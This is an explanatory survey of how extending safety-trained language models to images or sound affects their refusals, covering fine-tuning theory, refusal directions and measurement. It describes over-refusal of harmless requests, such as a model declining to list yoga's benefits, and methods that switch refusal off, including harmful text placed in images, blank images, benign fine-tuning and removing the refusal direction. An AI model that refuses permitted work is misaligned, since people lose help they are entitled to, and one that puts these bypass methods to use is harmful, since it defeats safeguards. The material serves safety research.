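# Which ways of extending a language model preserve its learned safety behavior

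## Refusal, values and the ways of extending a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Before releasing one as an assistant, developers usually train it further to decline harmful requests, such as for help with fraud, and answer the rest. Many later extend the model to take in images or sound. The safety training never covered these new kinds of input, and some ways of extending the model also alter the weights that the safety training shaped. Here, the *backbone* is the safety-trained language model that a developer extends, and a *modality* is a kind of input or output, such as text, images or sound.

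### How a language model comes to refuse

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Within a layer, a step called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, and a small network then transforms each position on its own. From the list at the last position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

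p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what each layer does. A refusal is text that the weights make likely after certain requests, and a standard transformer has no separate module for producing it.

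Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model sample requests with good answers, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make such answers more probable. In preference training, they supply pairs of answers with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs to train a scoring model, then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a scoring model. It is hard to say whether refusals learned in one way outlast those learned in the other. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) extended one model trained with RLHF (Llama-2 Chat) and one with supervised training only (Tulu-2), but their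 main results don't include a safety score for Tulu-2 before the extension.

### Ways of adding a modality

Most extensions begin with an encoder, a separate network that turns an image or a stretch of sound into lists of numbers. An image encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and produces one list per square. The methods differ in how these lists reach the backbone and in which weights the new training can change. Weights that the training does not change are called *frozen*.

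The lightest method trains only a *projector*, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the backbone processes as if they were words. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) trained a projector of about 50 million weights in front of a frozen language model of 743 billion. *Cross-attention insertion* adds new layers between the existing ones, through which the backbone receives image or sound features. A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. *Full fine-tuning* may change every weight of the backbone. In *early fusion*, all modalities pass through the same layers as one sequence from the start of training.

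| Method | Weights that training changes | Weights that stay frozen | Can the text-only computation change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector only | The projector | The whole backbone | No |
| Cross-attention insertion | The new layers, often the encoder too | The whole backbone, in the frozen form of the method | No, if the model skips the new layers when there is no image |
| Low-rank adapter | The thin matrices, usually a projector too | The backbone's original matrices | Yes, unless someone switches the adapter off for text |
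| Full fine-tuning | Potentially the whole backbone, plus a projector | None of the backbone | Yes |
| Early fusion | All of them, from the start | None | There is no earlier text-only model to compare with |

The "no" in the last column follows from arithmetic, because the same weights applied to the same tokens give the same probabilities. In practice, developers combine the methods. For example, the widely used LLaVA models have both a projector and a fine-tuned backbone. A *unified model*, which both understands and generates images or sound, can be built by fine-tuning or early fusion.

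*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field differently, into late, mid and early fusion, by how deeply the modalities mix. That scheme suits questions about capability, but for safety it is more useful to ask which weights change. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) states, citing earlier work, that models lose more safety when fine-tuning changes a larger share of their weights. If this is right, the table lists the methods roughly from safest to riskiest, at least for text.

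### Retention and carry-over

The phrase "at least for text" matters because an extended model can fail separately at retention and at carry-over. *Retention* is how much of the backbone's safety behavior survives on the inputs it already handled, mainly text. *Carry-over* is how much of the safety behavior learned from text also appears on the new modality.

If a backbone refuses the request "Write a text message that tricks a pensioner into giving away a bank password," and the extended model still refuses when a user types the same sentence, the extended model has retained the behavior. If the user instead attaches a picture of the sentence and types only "Do what the image asks," a refusal is carry-over. Putting a projector in front of a frozen backbone guarantees that the model will still refuse the typed request, as long as nothing else in the setup has changed, but not that it will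 refuse the one in the picture.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, ran nearly this test on ten vision-language models. They presented each of 472 harmful intents as a typed request, then as writing inside an image, accompanied by a neutral typed instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. Eight of the ten models refused less often when the request was in the image. The refusal rate fell most for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from 79.2% to 61.7%, and barely changed for Qwen3-VL-32B, from 97.8% to 97.6%. Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate rose from 94.5% to 99.5%.

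Other tests found that refusal drops much more when images are added. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, used 972 requests in matching text-only and text-with-image forms and found refusal about 32 percentage points lower with images, averaged over four open models. Because a model may answer only because the image makes the user's intent less clear, the researchers had two other models compare the two forms. Both judged the intent to be the same in at least 97% of the unsafe pairs. The choice of models does not explain the whole difference from the first study, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in both. Its refusal rate fell by 12 points in the first study and from roughly 80% to below 50% in *MMAligner*. How well refusal carries over to images evidently depends on how the tester builds them, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

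Refusal can also be less frequent when a model produces a new kind of output. Some vision-language models can answer by marking a point or drawing a box on an image, which a robot or software agent can then act on. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Gatys and Palaskar, 2026) compared harmful requests for a written answer with the same requests for a point or box. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for points and boxes, depending on the subject area.

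### Measuring refusal

The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests the model declines. A high refusal rate is good when the requests are harmful but a defect when they are harmless. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful.

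An invented example shows why one number is not enough. Two models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with alarming wording.

| | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 |
| Model B | 0 | 100 |

Model B has a lower attack success rate than the other model, 0% compared with 8%, but it also refuses every prompt. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test to identify such models, with 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 Chat, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

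With both kinds of request in hand, a tester can separate a model's ability to tell them apart from its general readiness to refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, borrow the method from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

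d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

A higher d′ means the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both. Attaching a blank white image to typed requests raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90.1% to 96.8% for harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% for harmless ones. This lowered d′ from about 1.5 to 1.2, so the model refused more often but became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

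Researchers mostly use software to decide what counts as a refusal or a harmful answer: lists of refusal phrases, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, or a second language model with written instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. Their attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One classifier missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama-3 and rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable. Another flagged refusals as harmful, mostly refusals of requests about bombs and other weapons, and rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable.

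*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a worse result, with automatic judges agreeing with human labels little more often than chance. However, its human annotators saw only answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy cases, especially plain refusals. Judges are more reliable when they assess only whether a model refused. In the blank-image experiments, two judge models agreed on this in 95.3% of about 86,000 answers. A difference of a few percentage points in attack success between two papers with different judges is therefore almost uninformative, but a thirty-point difference under one judge is probably meaningful.

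### Comparing a model with its own backbone

The basic way to test whether an extension preserves safety behavior is to give the backbone and the extended model the same text requests and score both with the same judge. A 40% attack success rate for the extended model alone does not show that the extension caused the failures, since the backbone may have failed just as often.

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, made an early version of this comparison with three pairs of models, labeling the answers by hand. All three extended models gave more harmful answers than their backbones. LLaVA's rate of harmful answers exceeded that of its backbone, Vicuna, by 6 points on plain questions and by 27.5 points when the question followed a jailbreak prompt, a text designed to stop the model from refusing. But the extended models always received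 an image, even in the tests meant to represent text-only use, where it was blank white. In the later blank-image experiments, such an image by itself clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of 22 model settings, in either direction. The 2024 gaps may therefore reflect both a loss of safety behavior and an effect of the image.

Differences in training history are a bigger problem for these comparisons. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six extended models with their listed backbones on HarmBench, a set of harmful text requests. Attack success rose in four pairs and fell in two, although the paper's discussion mentions only one exception to the rise. Three of the six list the same backbone, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which scored 15.9%. Two of its extensions, from the LLaVA family, scored 34.1% and 36.0%, while the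 third, Qwen2-VL, scored 11.4%. Qwen2-VL was trained on more than 1.4 trillion multimodal tokens, and the other two on roughly ten million examples or fewer. A developer may also have added safety training after the extension, or started from a different checkpoint than the one listed. Any of these could explain the different results, and comparing the finished models cannot show which does. In the other pair where attack success fell, Qwen2-Audio dropped from 8.2% to 0.0%, but its mathematics score also fell from 8.6% to 2.2%, and a model that answers badly in general will also give few usable harmful answers.

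Extending a model oneself gives a cleaner test. Lee and colleagues started from Llama-2 Chat 7B, removed every training example that a text classifier or an image filter flagged as unsafe, and added no safety training in the basic run. Attack success on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Refusal of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so the backbone had been badly over-cautious, and part of the change was a general drop in its tendency to refuse. Attack success reached 96.2% on image tests, but those tests contain different requests, so the gap between 54.4% and 96.2% does not measure how well refusal carries over from text to images. The comparison still needs a control in which the same backbone gets an equal amount of further training on harmless text alone. Without that control, we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from images in particular and how much from catastrophic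 forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when new training changes the weights it relied on.

### Values beyond refusal

Besides refusals, safety training affects how a model weighs one person's interests against another's, whether it gives in under pressure, and whether its character stays steady through a long conversation. Researchers measure these far less often than refusals, partly because a refusal is visible in a single answer, whereas assessing a moral outlook requires many related cases.

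The best-controlled evidence is about whether a model's values carry over from text to pictures. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same moral dilemmas as text, as pictures, and as captions the model had first written from the pictures. In text, the likelihood that Llama-3.2-90B would sacrifice some people to save others rose from 0.1 when ten would die for each one saved to 0.6 when ten would be saved for each one who died. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. Captions gave results close to text, and the models read the writing in the pictures almost perfectly, so misreading is an unlikely cause.

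Whether an extended model retains its values is harder to test, because its moral judgments are unstable to begin with. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed how moral scenarios were presented without changing the moral facts, for example by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong or by pasting a check mark onto the picture. Across 23 models and five such manipulations, the verdict flipped 40.3% of the time on average. The study compared each model with itself, so it does not show whether the extension made the model's judgments less stable. A comparison with the backbone language model would have to find a larger change in verdicts than changes in presentation alone produce.

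There is even less evidence on character. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) reports that prompts that give text models a personality work only to a limited extent in multimodal models. A character trained into the weights might carry over better or worse than one set by a prompt.

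## Why new training can overwrite refusal

Continual learning studies how to train one network on several tasks in turn. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task makes the network worse at earlier ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models, treating safety training as the first task and any later fine-tuning as the second. Extending a model to images or sound fits the same scheme. If the new training data is pictures with captions, for example, the training loss measures only how well the model reproduces the captions. That loss does not rise when the model stops refusing harmful requests, so training will alter the weights behind refusal whenever doing so makes the captions slightly better.

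### What a weight change costs

Let θ stand for the backbone's weights at the end of safety training and L(θ) for its safety loss. A natural choice for L is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the desired answers, mostly refusals, over a fixed set of harmful requests. If the extension changes the weights by d, then for small d a Taylor expansion gives

L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

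Here g is the gradient, which gives the slope of the safety loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly those slopes change as the weights change.

The gradient term, g·d, vanishes if safety training has reached a minimum of L, because the slope there is zero in every direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes an ideal case of this kind, in which the model's probabilities match the desired answers exactly. The rise in safety loss then equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' answers to the safety requests. The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible outputs, and it is zero only if p and q are identical. In this ideal case, H also equals the Fisher information matrix F, which researchers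 can estimate from first derivatives alone. Since dᵀFd is never negative, no small change can then make the model safer.

Real models are unlikely to be exactly at such a minimum. Developers usually train for helpfulness and safety together, and the gradients of the two losses cancel where their sum is lowest, without either being zero. From that point, a step that makes the model more helpful immediately raises the safety loss. Researchers call this *gradient conflict*.

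Suppose, though, that the gradient term is zero, and consider two directions in which the weights could move, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 1. A step of length 0.2 costs

- ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2.0 in the steep direction,
- ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.02 in the flat one.

Because L is a negative log-probability, a rise of 2.0 reduces the probability of a typical refusal to e⁻², or about 14%, of its earlier value. A rise of 0.02 leaves it at 98% of that value. A step in the flat direction would have to be ten times as long to raise L by 2.0. A step of length 0.2 halfway between the two directions raises L by 1.01.

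More generally, if H has curvatures λᵢ along its principal directions and the update makes an angle φᵢ with the i-th of them, the curvature term is

½ ‖d‖² × Σ λᵢ cos²φᵢ.

The loss of safety depends on the length of the update multiplied by its overlap with the steep directions. A large update can therefore be harmless if it has little overlap, and a small one can do serious damage if it has a lot. This means the rule in Ye and colleagues' survey, that models lose more safety when fine-tuning changes a larger share of their weights, is only a tendency.

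### Why harmless data moves the sensitive weights

If updates pointed in random directions, they would do little damage to refusal. Springer and colleagues show that a random step of length η in a model with n weights raises the safety loss by η² × Tr(F) / 2n on average, where Tr(F) is the sum of the curvatures. In a model with 7 billion weights, ten directions of curvature 100 and no curvature elsewhere, a random step of length 0.2 raises the loss by about 0.000000003, because almost none of the step lies along the ten curved directions.

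Fine-tuning on benign data can severely weaken refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Refusal is sensitive to weight changes in certain directions, and the fine-tuning updates evidently overlap with those directions much more than would be expected by chance.

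Gradient conflict is one possible reason new training overwrites refusal. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful data. Attacks still succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. Another selection method gave 66.7%. So gradient conflict makes the damage worse, but most of the damage occurs even without the examples that cause the most conflict.

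Springer and colleagues offer an explanation for the rest. Let g₂ and H₂ be the gradient and Hessian of the *new* task's loss. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g₂ + ½ t² H₂g₂.

Even if g₂ is at right angles to every direction that matters for safety, H₂g₂ may not be. In that case, the training path starts out safe but bends toward those directions, and the distance it travels along them grows with t², where t is training time. The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by sixteen. This would explain why refusal can seem stable at first and then collapse, and why a defense that removes the dangerous part of the update only at the start of training would fail later.

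The theorem assumes that the new task's curvature pushes the weights toward the sensitive directions, so the paper goes too far in calling the resulting loss of safety inevitable. Computing that push for a real model took too much computation, so the researchers measured overlap instead. They trained two small models on seven datasets and computed dᵀFd, in compressed form, from the finished weight changes. With full fine-tuning, this score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, except for one set of Alpaca examples selected for its resemblance to harmful data. With low-rank adapters, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Because the score requires the finished weights, a developer can't use it to check whether training is dangerous before doing it.

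A simpler reason for the overlap may be that no directions in the model's weights are specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training and extracted its main directions. They then trained the safe model further, on mathematics problems in one run and harmful answers in another, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. These parts improved the model's mathematics and increased its harmfulness more than equally large parts in random directions did. When they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the main directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill both fell. The pattern held across five Llama and Qwen models.

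This is evidence against the idea that a developer could isolate a "safety part" of the weights and train everything else freely, since a new task will often need the same directions that refusal depends on. It does not refute Springer and colleagues, who identify sensitive directions from curvature rather than from weight differences. A direction can matter a great deal for refusal and also be useful for mathematics.

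### Three families of remedy

Continual-learning methods reduce forgetting in different ways. *Rehearsal* mixes examples of the old task into the new training data, so forgetting the old task raises the total loss. To preserve refusal, the examples mixed in with the captions would be harmful requests paired with refusals. *Penalties on weight change* leave the data unchanged and add a term to the loss that penalizes moving away from the old weights. The best-known of these, elastic weight consolidation (2017), gives a larger penalty to changes in weights with high Fisher information, which amounts to adding a simplified version of the curvature term to the training loss.

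*Isolation* trains new parameters for the new task and leaves the old ones fixed. In progressive networks, introduced in 2016, each new task gets its own column of layers. The new column can use the outputs of the older columns but sends nothing back to them, so the network performs the old tasks exactly as before.

Extensions that freeze the backbone belong to the isolation family. As long as a typed request skips any inserted layers, d = 0 and the safety loss does not rise, regardless of the curvature or the length of training. These extensions resemble progressive networks, but a progressive network's old columns keep processing the kind of input they were trained on, whereas a projector sends a new kind of vector through the old layers.

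While a low-rank adapter is on, the model processes typed requests with weights changed by d = BA. Storing BA in a separate file does not affect the safety loss, so it does not isolate the model's safety behavior from the new training.

### Why refusal may be easier to lose than knowledge

Guo and colleagues found that the new training also reduced knowledge, but less than it reduced refusal. After the 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and Qwen's fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. They also found that the curvature was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. Among the 64 steepest directions in each block of weights, the single steepest accounted for 49% of the total curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions. A behavior that depends on fewer directions is more easily lost when those directions change.

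Guo and colleagues' training was harsh enough to damage the model's general ability. With 5,000 examples instead of 100, Llama's MMLU score dropped to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained the same Llama model on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset, and found an attack success rate of only 9.8%. Guo and colleagues had reported 66.9% after 100 Dolly examples, but they used a learning rate two and a half times as high and five passes through the data instead of three. The two groups also tested with different harmful requests. Refusal is fragile in both studies, but how quickly it is lost depends heavily on the training settings.

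#### A direction for refusal

Refusal can depend on a single direction in a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this direction by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones. They found a direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

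Later work complicates the finding that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes 2025 findings that whole families of directions can control refusal and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of vague questions and of tasks the model cannot do. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% for the kinds unrelated to safety. For harmful requests, the original finding largely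 stands, since changing one direction, or a few, is enough to switch refusal off.

How fine-tuning affects the refusal direction is less settled. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that the direction drifts during instruction tuning and that limiting the drift reduces the loss of safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the original direction still works after fine-tuning. In a version of Llama-2 Chat fine-tuned on medical text, strengthening the original model's refusal direction in the weights reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from 31% to 4%. Strengthening the fine-tuned model's own direction reduced it only to 25%. However, this model had kept its ordinary refusals, with an attack success rate of 0% on harmful requests made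 without a jailbreak, so the result concerns resistance to attack and does not show that the direction survives when fine-tuning has destroyed ordinary refusal.

Guo and colleagues decoded the activations after each layer of a Llama model whose refusals had collapsed. The signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal, which they take to mean that the damage lies in the last layers. But the final layer's output almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage had occurred. The surviving refusal signal is better evidence for their claim. It also fits their finding that ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back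 to 0% after the 100-example training, since a model that could no longer recognize harmful requests would probably need more. The benchmarks they ran after this repair test knowledge and reading, so they would not show whether the model had begun to refuse too much.

#### The first few words

Refusal may also be fragile because it depends so much on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." Its probabilities differed from those of the version without safety training mainly over the first few tokens. When the researchers started that version's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot," its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Much of what safety training had added was therefore the habit of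 starting with a refusal, and ordinary language modeling produced the rest of the answer.

Fine-tuning can easily remove refusal behavior that depends on only the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their old values, attack success reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The weakness differs between models, since the same training without the penalty raised attack success on Gemma-1.1-7B only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Guo and colleagues later found a similar effect in two damaged Llama models. Starting the answer with an apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other, which had received much less safety training.

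Two later papers qualify the idea of shallow alignment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models still represent harmfulness internally far into a harmful answer, although they don't act on it. The signal becomes clear when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of preference training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the ordinary version between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, averaged over three models. Shallow alignment thus results from how developers usually train models, and better methods could change it.

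Refusal depends on the opening words of a response, which training for an extension can change. Caption data teaches a model to start describing the picture immediately, and visual questions often have one-word answers. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients damaged safety the most. These were often short-answer tasks, where the expected reply differed sharply from the long answers of a chat assistant. If the same is true of image training, datasets full of one-word answers should be among the more damaging.

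### Forgetting and the change in output

The curvature term is a statement about weights. In 2025 a group at MIT proposed that it is better to look at outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models in many ways and looked for a quantity that would predict how much they forgot. The best one was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the *new* task:

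average over new-task inputs x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)),

where π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one. If the original model starts its answers in one way 90% of the time and in another way 10% of the time, and the new model uses each half the time, this divergence is 0.37.

The most controlled test used a small image network. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained only on telling odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the new task with many different output distributions. The divergence explained 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the weight change, weighted by Fisher information much as in the curvature term, explained 58%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the divergence explained 71%.

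In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy answers that someone else wrote, which may be far from what it would have produced. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to where it started. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. But when the researchers trained the small network on supervised labels constructed to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore appears to depend on how far training moves the model's outputs rather than on which algorithm is used.

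Shenfeld and colleagues tested general skills such as coding and commonsense reasoning, not refusal. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting and also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. They traced this to training on answers the model generates as it learns. Supervised training caused nearly as little forgetting when the model generated new training answers before each pass through the data, but not when the original model generated the answers only once.

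Reinforcement learning can also weaken refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points after it learned by reinforcement to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A second model, which had received safety data late in pretraining, learned the arithmetic equally well, but its refusal rate fell by only 6.1 points. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tracked a safety score as fine-tuning on Alpaca moved models' outputs further from those of the original models. Models whose safety training had aimed for a flat region, where small changes do little damage, kept more of their score. The distance a model's outputs move is therefore a useful warning sign, but the loss of refusal at a given distance also depends on how the model learned to refuse.

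The divergence is harder to apply to a new modality than to text, because the original language model cannot take in images and so there is no π₀ to compare with on the new task. If a developer trains a projector with the backbone frozen before fine-tuning the backbone, the model at the end of the projector stage could serve as π₀. The same idea suggests that the usual training data will cause trouble, because people or other models wrote most of the captions and answers, and the backbone would have phrased them differently.

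### What to expect from each method

For typed requests, the account leads to these expectations.

| Method | Weight change d that a typed request meets | Expected retention |
|---|---|---|
| Projector only | Zero | Same refusals as the backbone |
| Cross-attention insertion, frozen backbone | Zero if the model skips the new layers | Same refusals when there is no image |
| Low-rank adapter | BA, unless someone switches it off | Some loss, usually less than with full fine-tuning, growing with the amount of training |
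| Full fine-tuning | Unrestricted | The largest loss, unless the new data includes safety examples |
| Early fusion | No separate extension step | No loss from extension, but later fine-tuning can still cause it |

The predictions for frozen backbones are the easiest to refute. If an extended model keeps its backbone's weights unchanged but refuses fewer typed requests than the backbone alone, something other than forgetting must be the cause, such as a different system prompt or a blank image attached to every request.

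The prediction for low-rank adapters is much less certain. Guo and colleagues found that attacks on Llama succeeded 2.4% of the time after training an adapter on 100 examples, compared with 75.4% after full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% and 71.2%, so the adapter's advantage shrank. Low rank also does not guarantee safety. If a change in one direction can switch refusal off, even a rank-one adapter can make that change, and whether it does depends on the new task.

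For early fusion, the order of training matters more than the architecture. If a developer trains on all modalities together and does the safety training last, there is no later training to overwrite it. If the developer instead converts a finished chat model into a unified one, the effect on safety behavior should be similar to that of full fine-tuning.

### Where the account stops working

The quadratic expansion is valid only for small changes, and extensions often involve large ones. Bach and colleagues describe aligned models as lying in a "safety basin," a region of weights where attack success stays low until it jumps at the edge. A quadratic formula cannot reproduce that jump. Part of the jump may come from how models choose their words. Suppose a model always picks the likeliest opening, and the probability of a refusal falls from 60% to 40% while that of a compliant opening rises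 from 40% to 60%. The safety loss rises by only 0.41, but the model switches from always refusing to always answering.

Low curvature of the safety loss at the start of new training does not prove that refusal will last. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had lowered this curvature by roughly a factor of 100 over most of the network. According to the formula, a heavily safety-trained model should therefore tolerate large changes, but training such a model on 100 benign examples raised attack success from 0% to 59.6%. A likely explanation is that the loss is almost flat when the model gives its refusals a probability close to 1, and becomes steep only once that probability has started to drop.

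Finally, L is an average over a particular set of requests, which for most backbones are all text. Both g and H come from the same requests, and L has no term for harmful requests in photographs or recordings. Two extended models could therefore have the same safety loss but respond differently to a harmful request in an image.

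## Why refusal learned from text can fail on images and sound

Refusal can fail on an image even when the extension changes none of the backbone's weights. Safety training teaches the backbone to refuse when harmful text puts its activations in certain states. A photograph or recording can produce states that never occurred during that training, so the model's behavior in them is largely accidental.

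A simplified model shows what can go wrong. Suppose the backbone refuses whenever its activation h at the end of a request reaches far enough along a refusal direction r:

r·h ≥ τ.

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above a threshold τ of 3, and that harmful typed requests score 5 and harmless ones score 1. Attaching an image might lower every score by 3, whatever the image shows. Harmful typed requests would then score 2, and the model would answer them. If the image instead raised every score by 3, harmless requests would score 4, and the model would refuse them. This kind of error is an *offset*, and subtracting a constant would correct it.

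The other kind of error is a *weak signal*, which matters when the harm is in the picture instead of the typed words. A harmful sentence raises the score from 1 to 5, but a picture with the same meaning might raise it only to 2. Adding a constant to the score can't fix this without bringing harmless pictures close to the threshold too.

### The effect of attaching any image

The first detailed evidence for an offset dates from 2024. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested three extensions of the language model Vicuna. Their main test set pairs 1,110 harmful typed requests with harmless photographs that the model does not need in order to answer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

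| Input | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Typed request alone | 1.9% |
| Request with a written caption of the photograph | 5.5% |
| Request with the photograph | 61.5% |
| Request with the photograph blurred by random noise | 57.2% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.9% |

A blank image did nearly as much damage as a real one, so the content of the photographs explains little of the effect. When the researchers plotted the last layer's activations in two dimensions, inputs with and without images formed separate clusters. The plot alone can't show that this difference causes the unsafe answers, so they tried to remove it. Their method, cross-modality representation manipulation (CMRM), runs the request once without an image and once with a meaningless one, then adds the difference to the activations:

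h* = h(text, image) + α [h(text) − h(text, meaningless image)].

With α = 1, unsafe answers fell to 3.2% when the researchers computed the difference for each request, and to 5.4% when they used a single direction for all of them. Accuracy on a science quiz fell from 68% to about 66%. Setting α to 2 pushed the activations too far and spoiled the answers.

If the attached image is meaningless, the formula with α = 1 returns h(text), the state the model would have reached without an image, so this recovery is not very surprising. The harmful request was in the typed words, and CMRM mostly cancels the image's distracting effect. The experiment does show that the loss of refusal comes from the change in activations.

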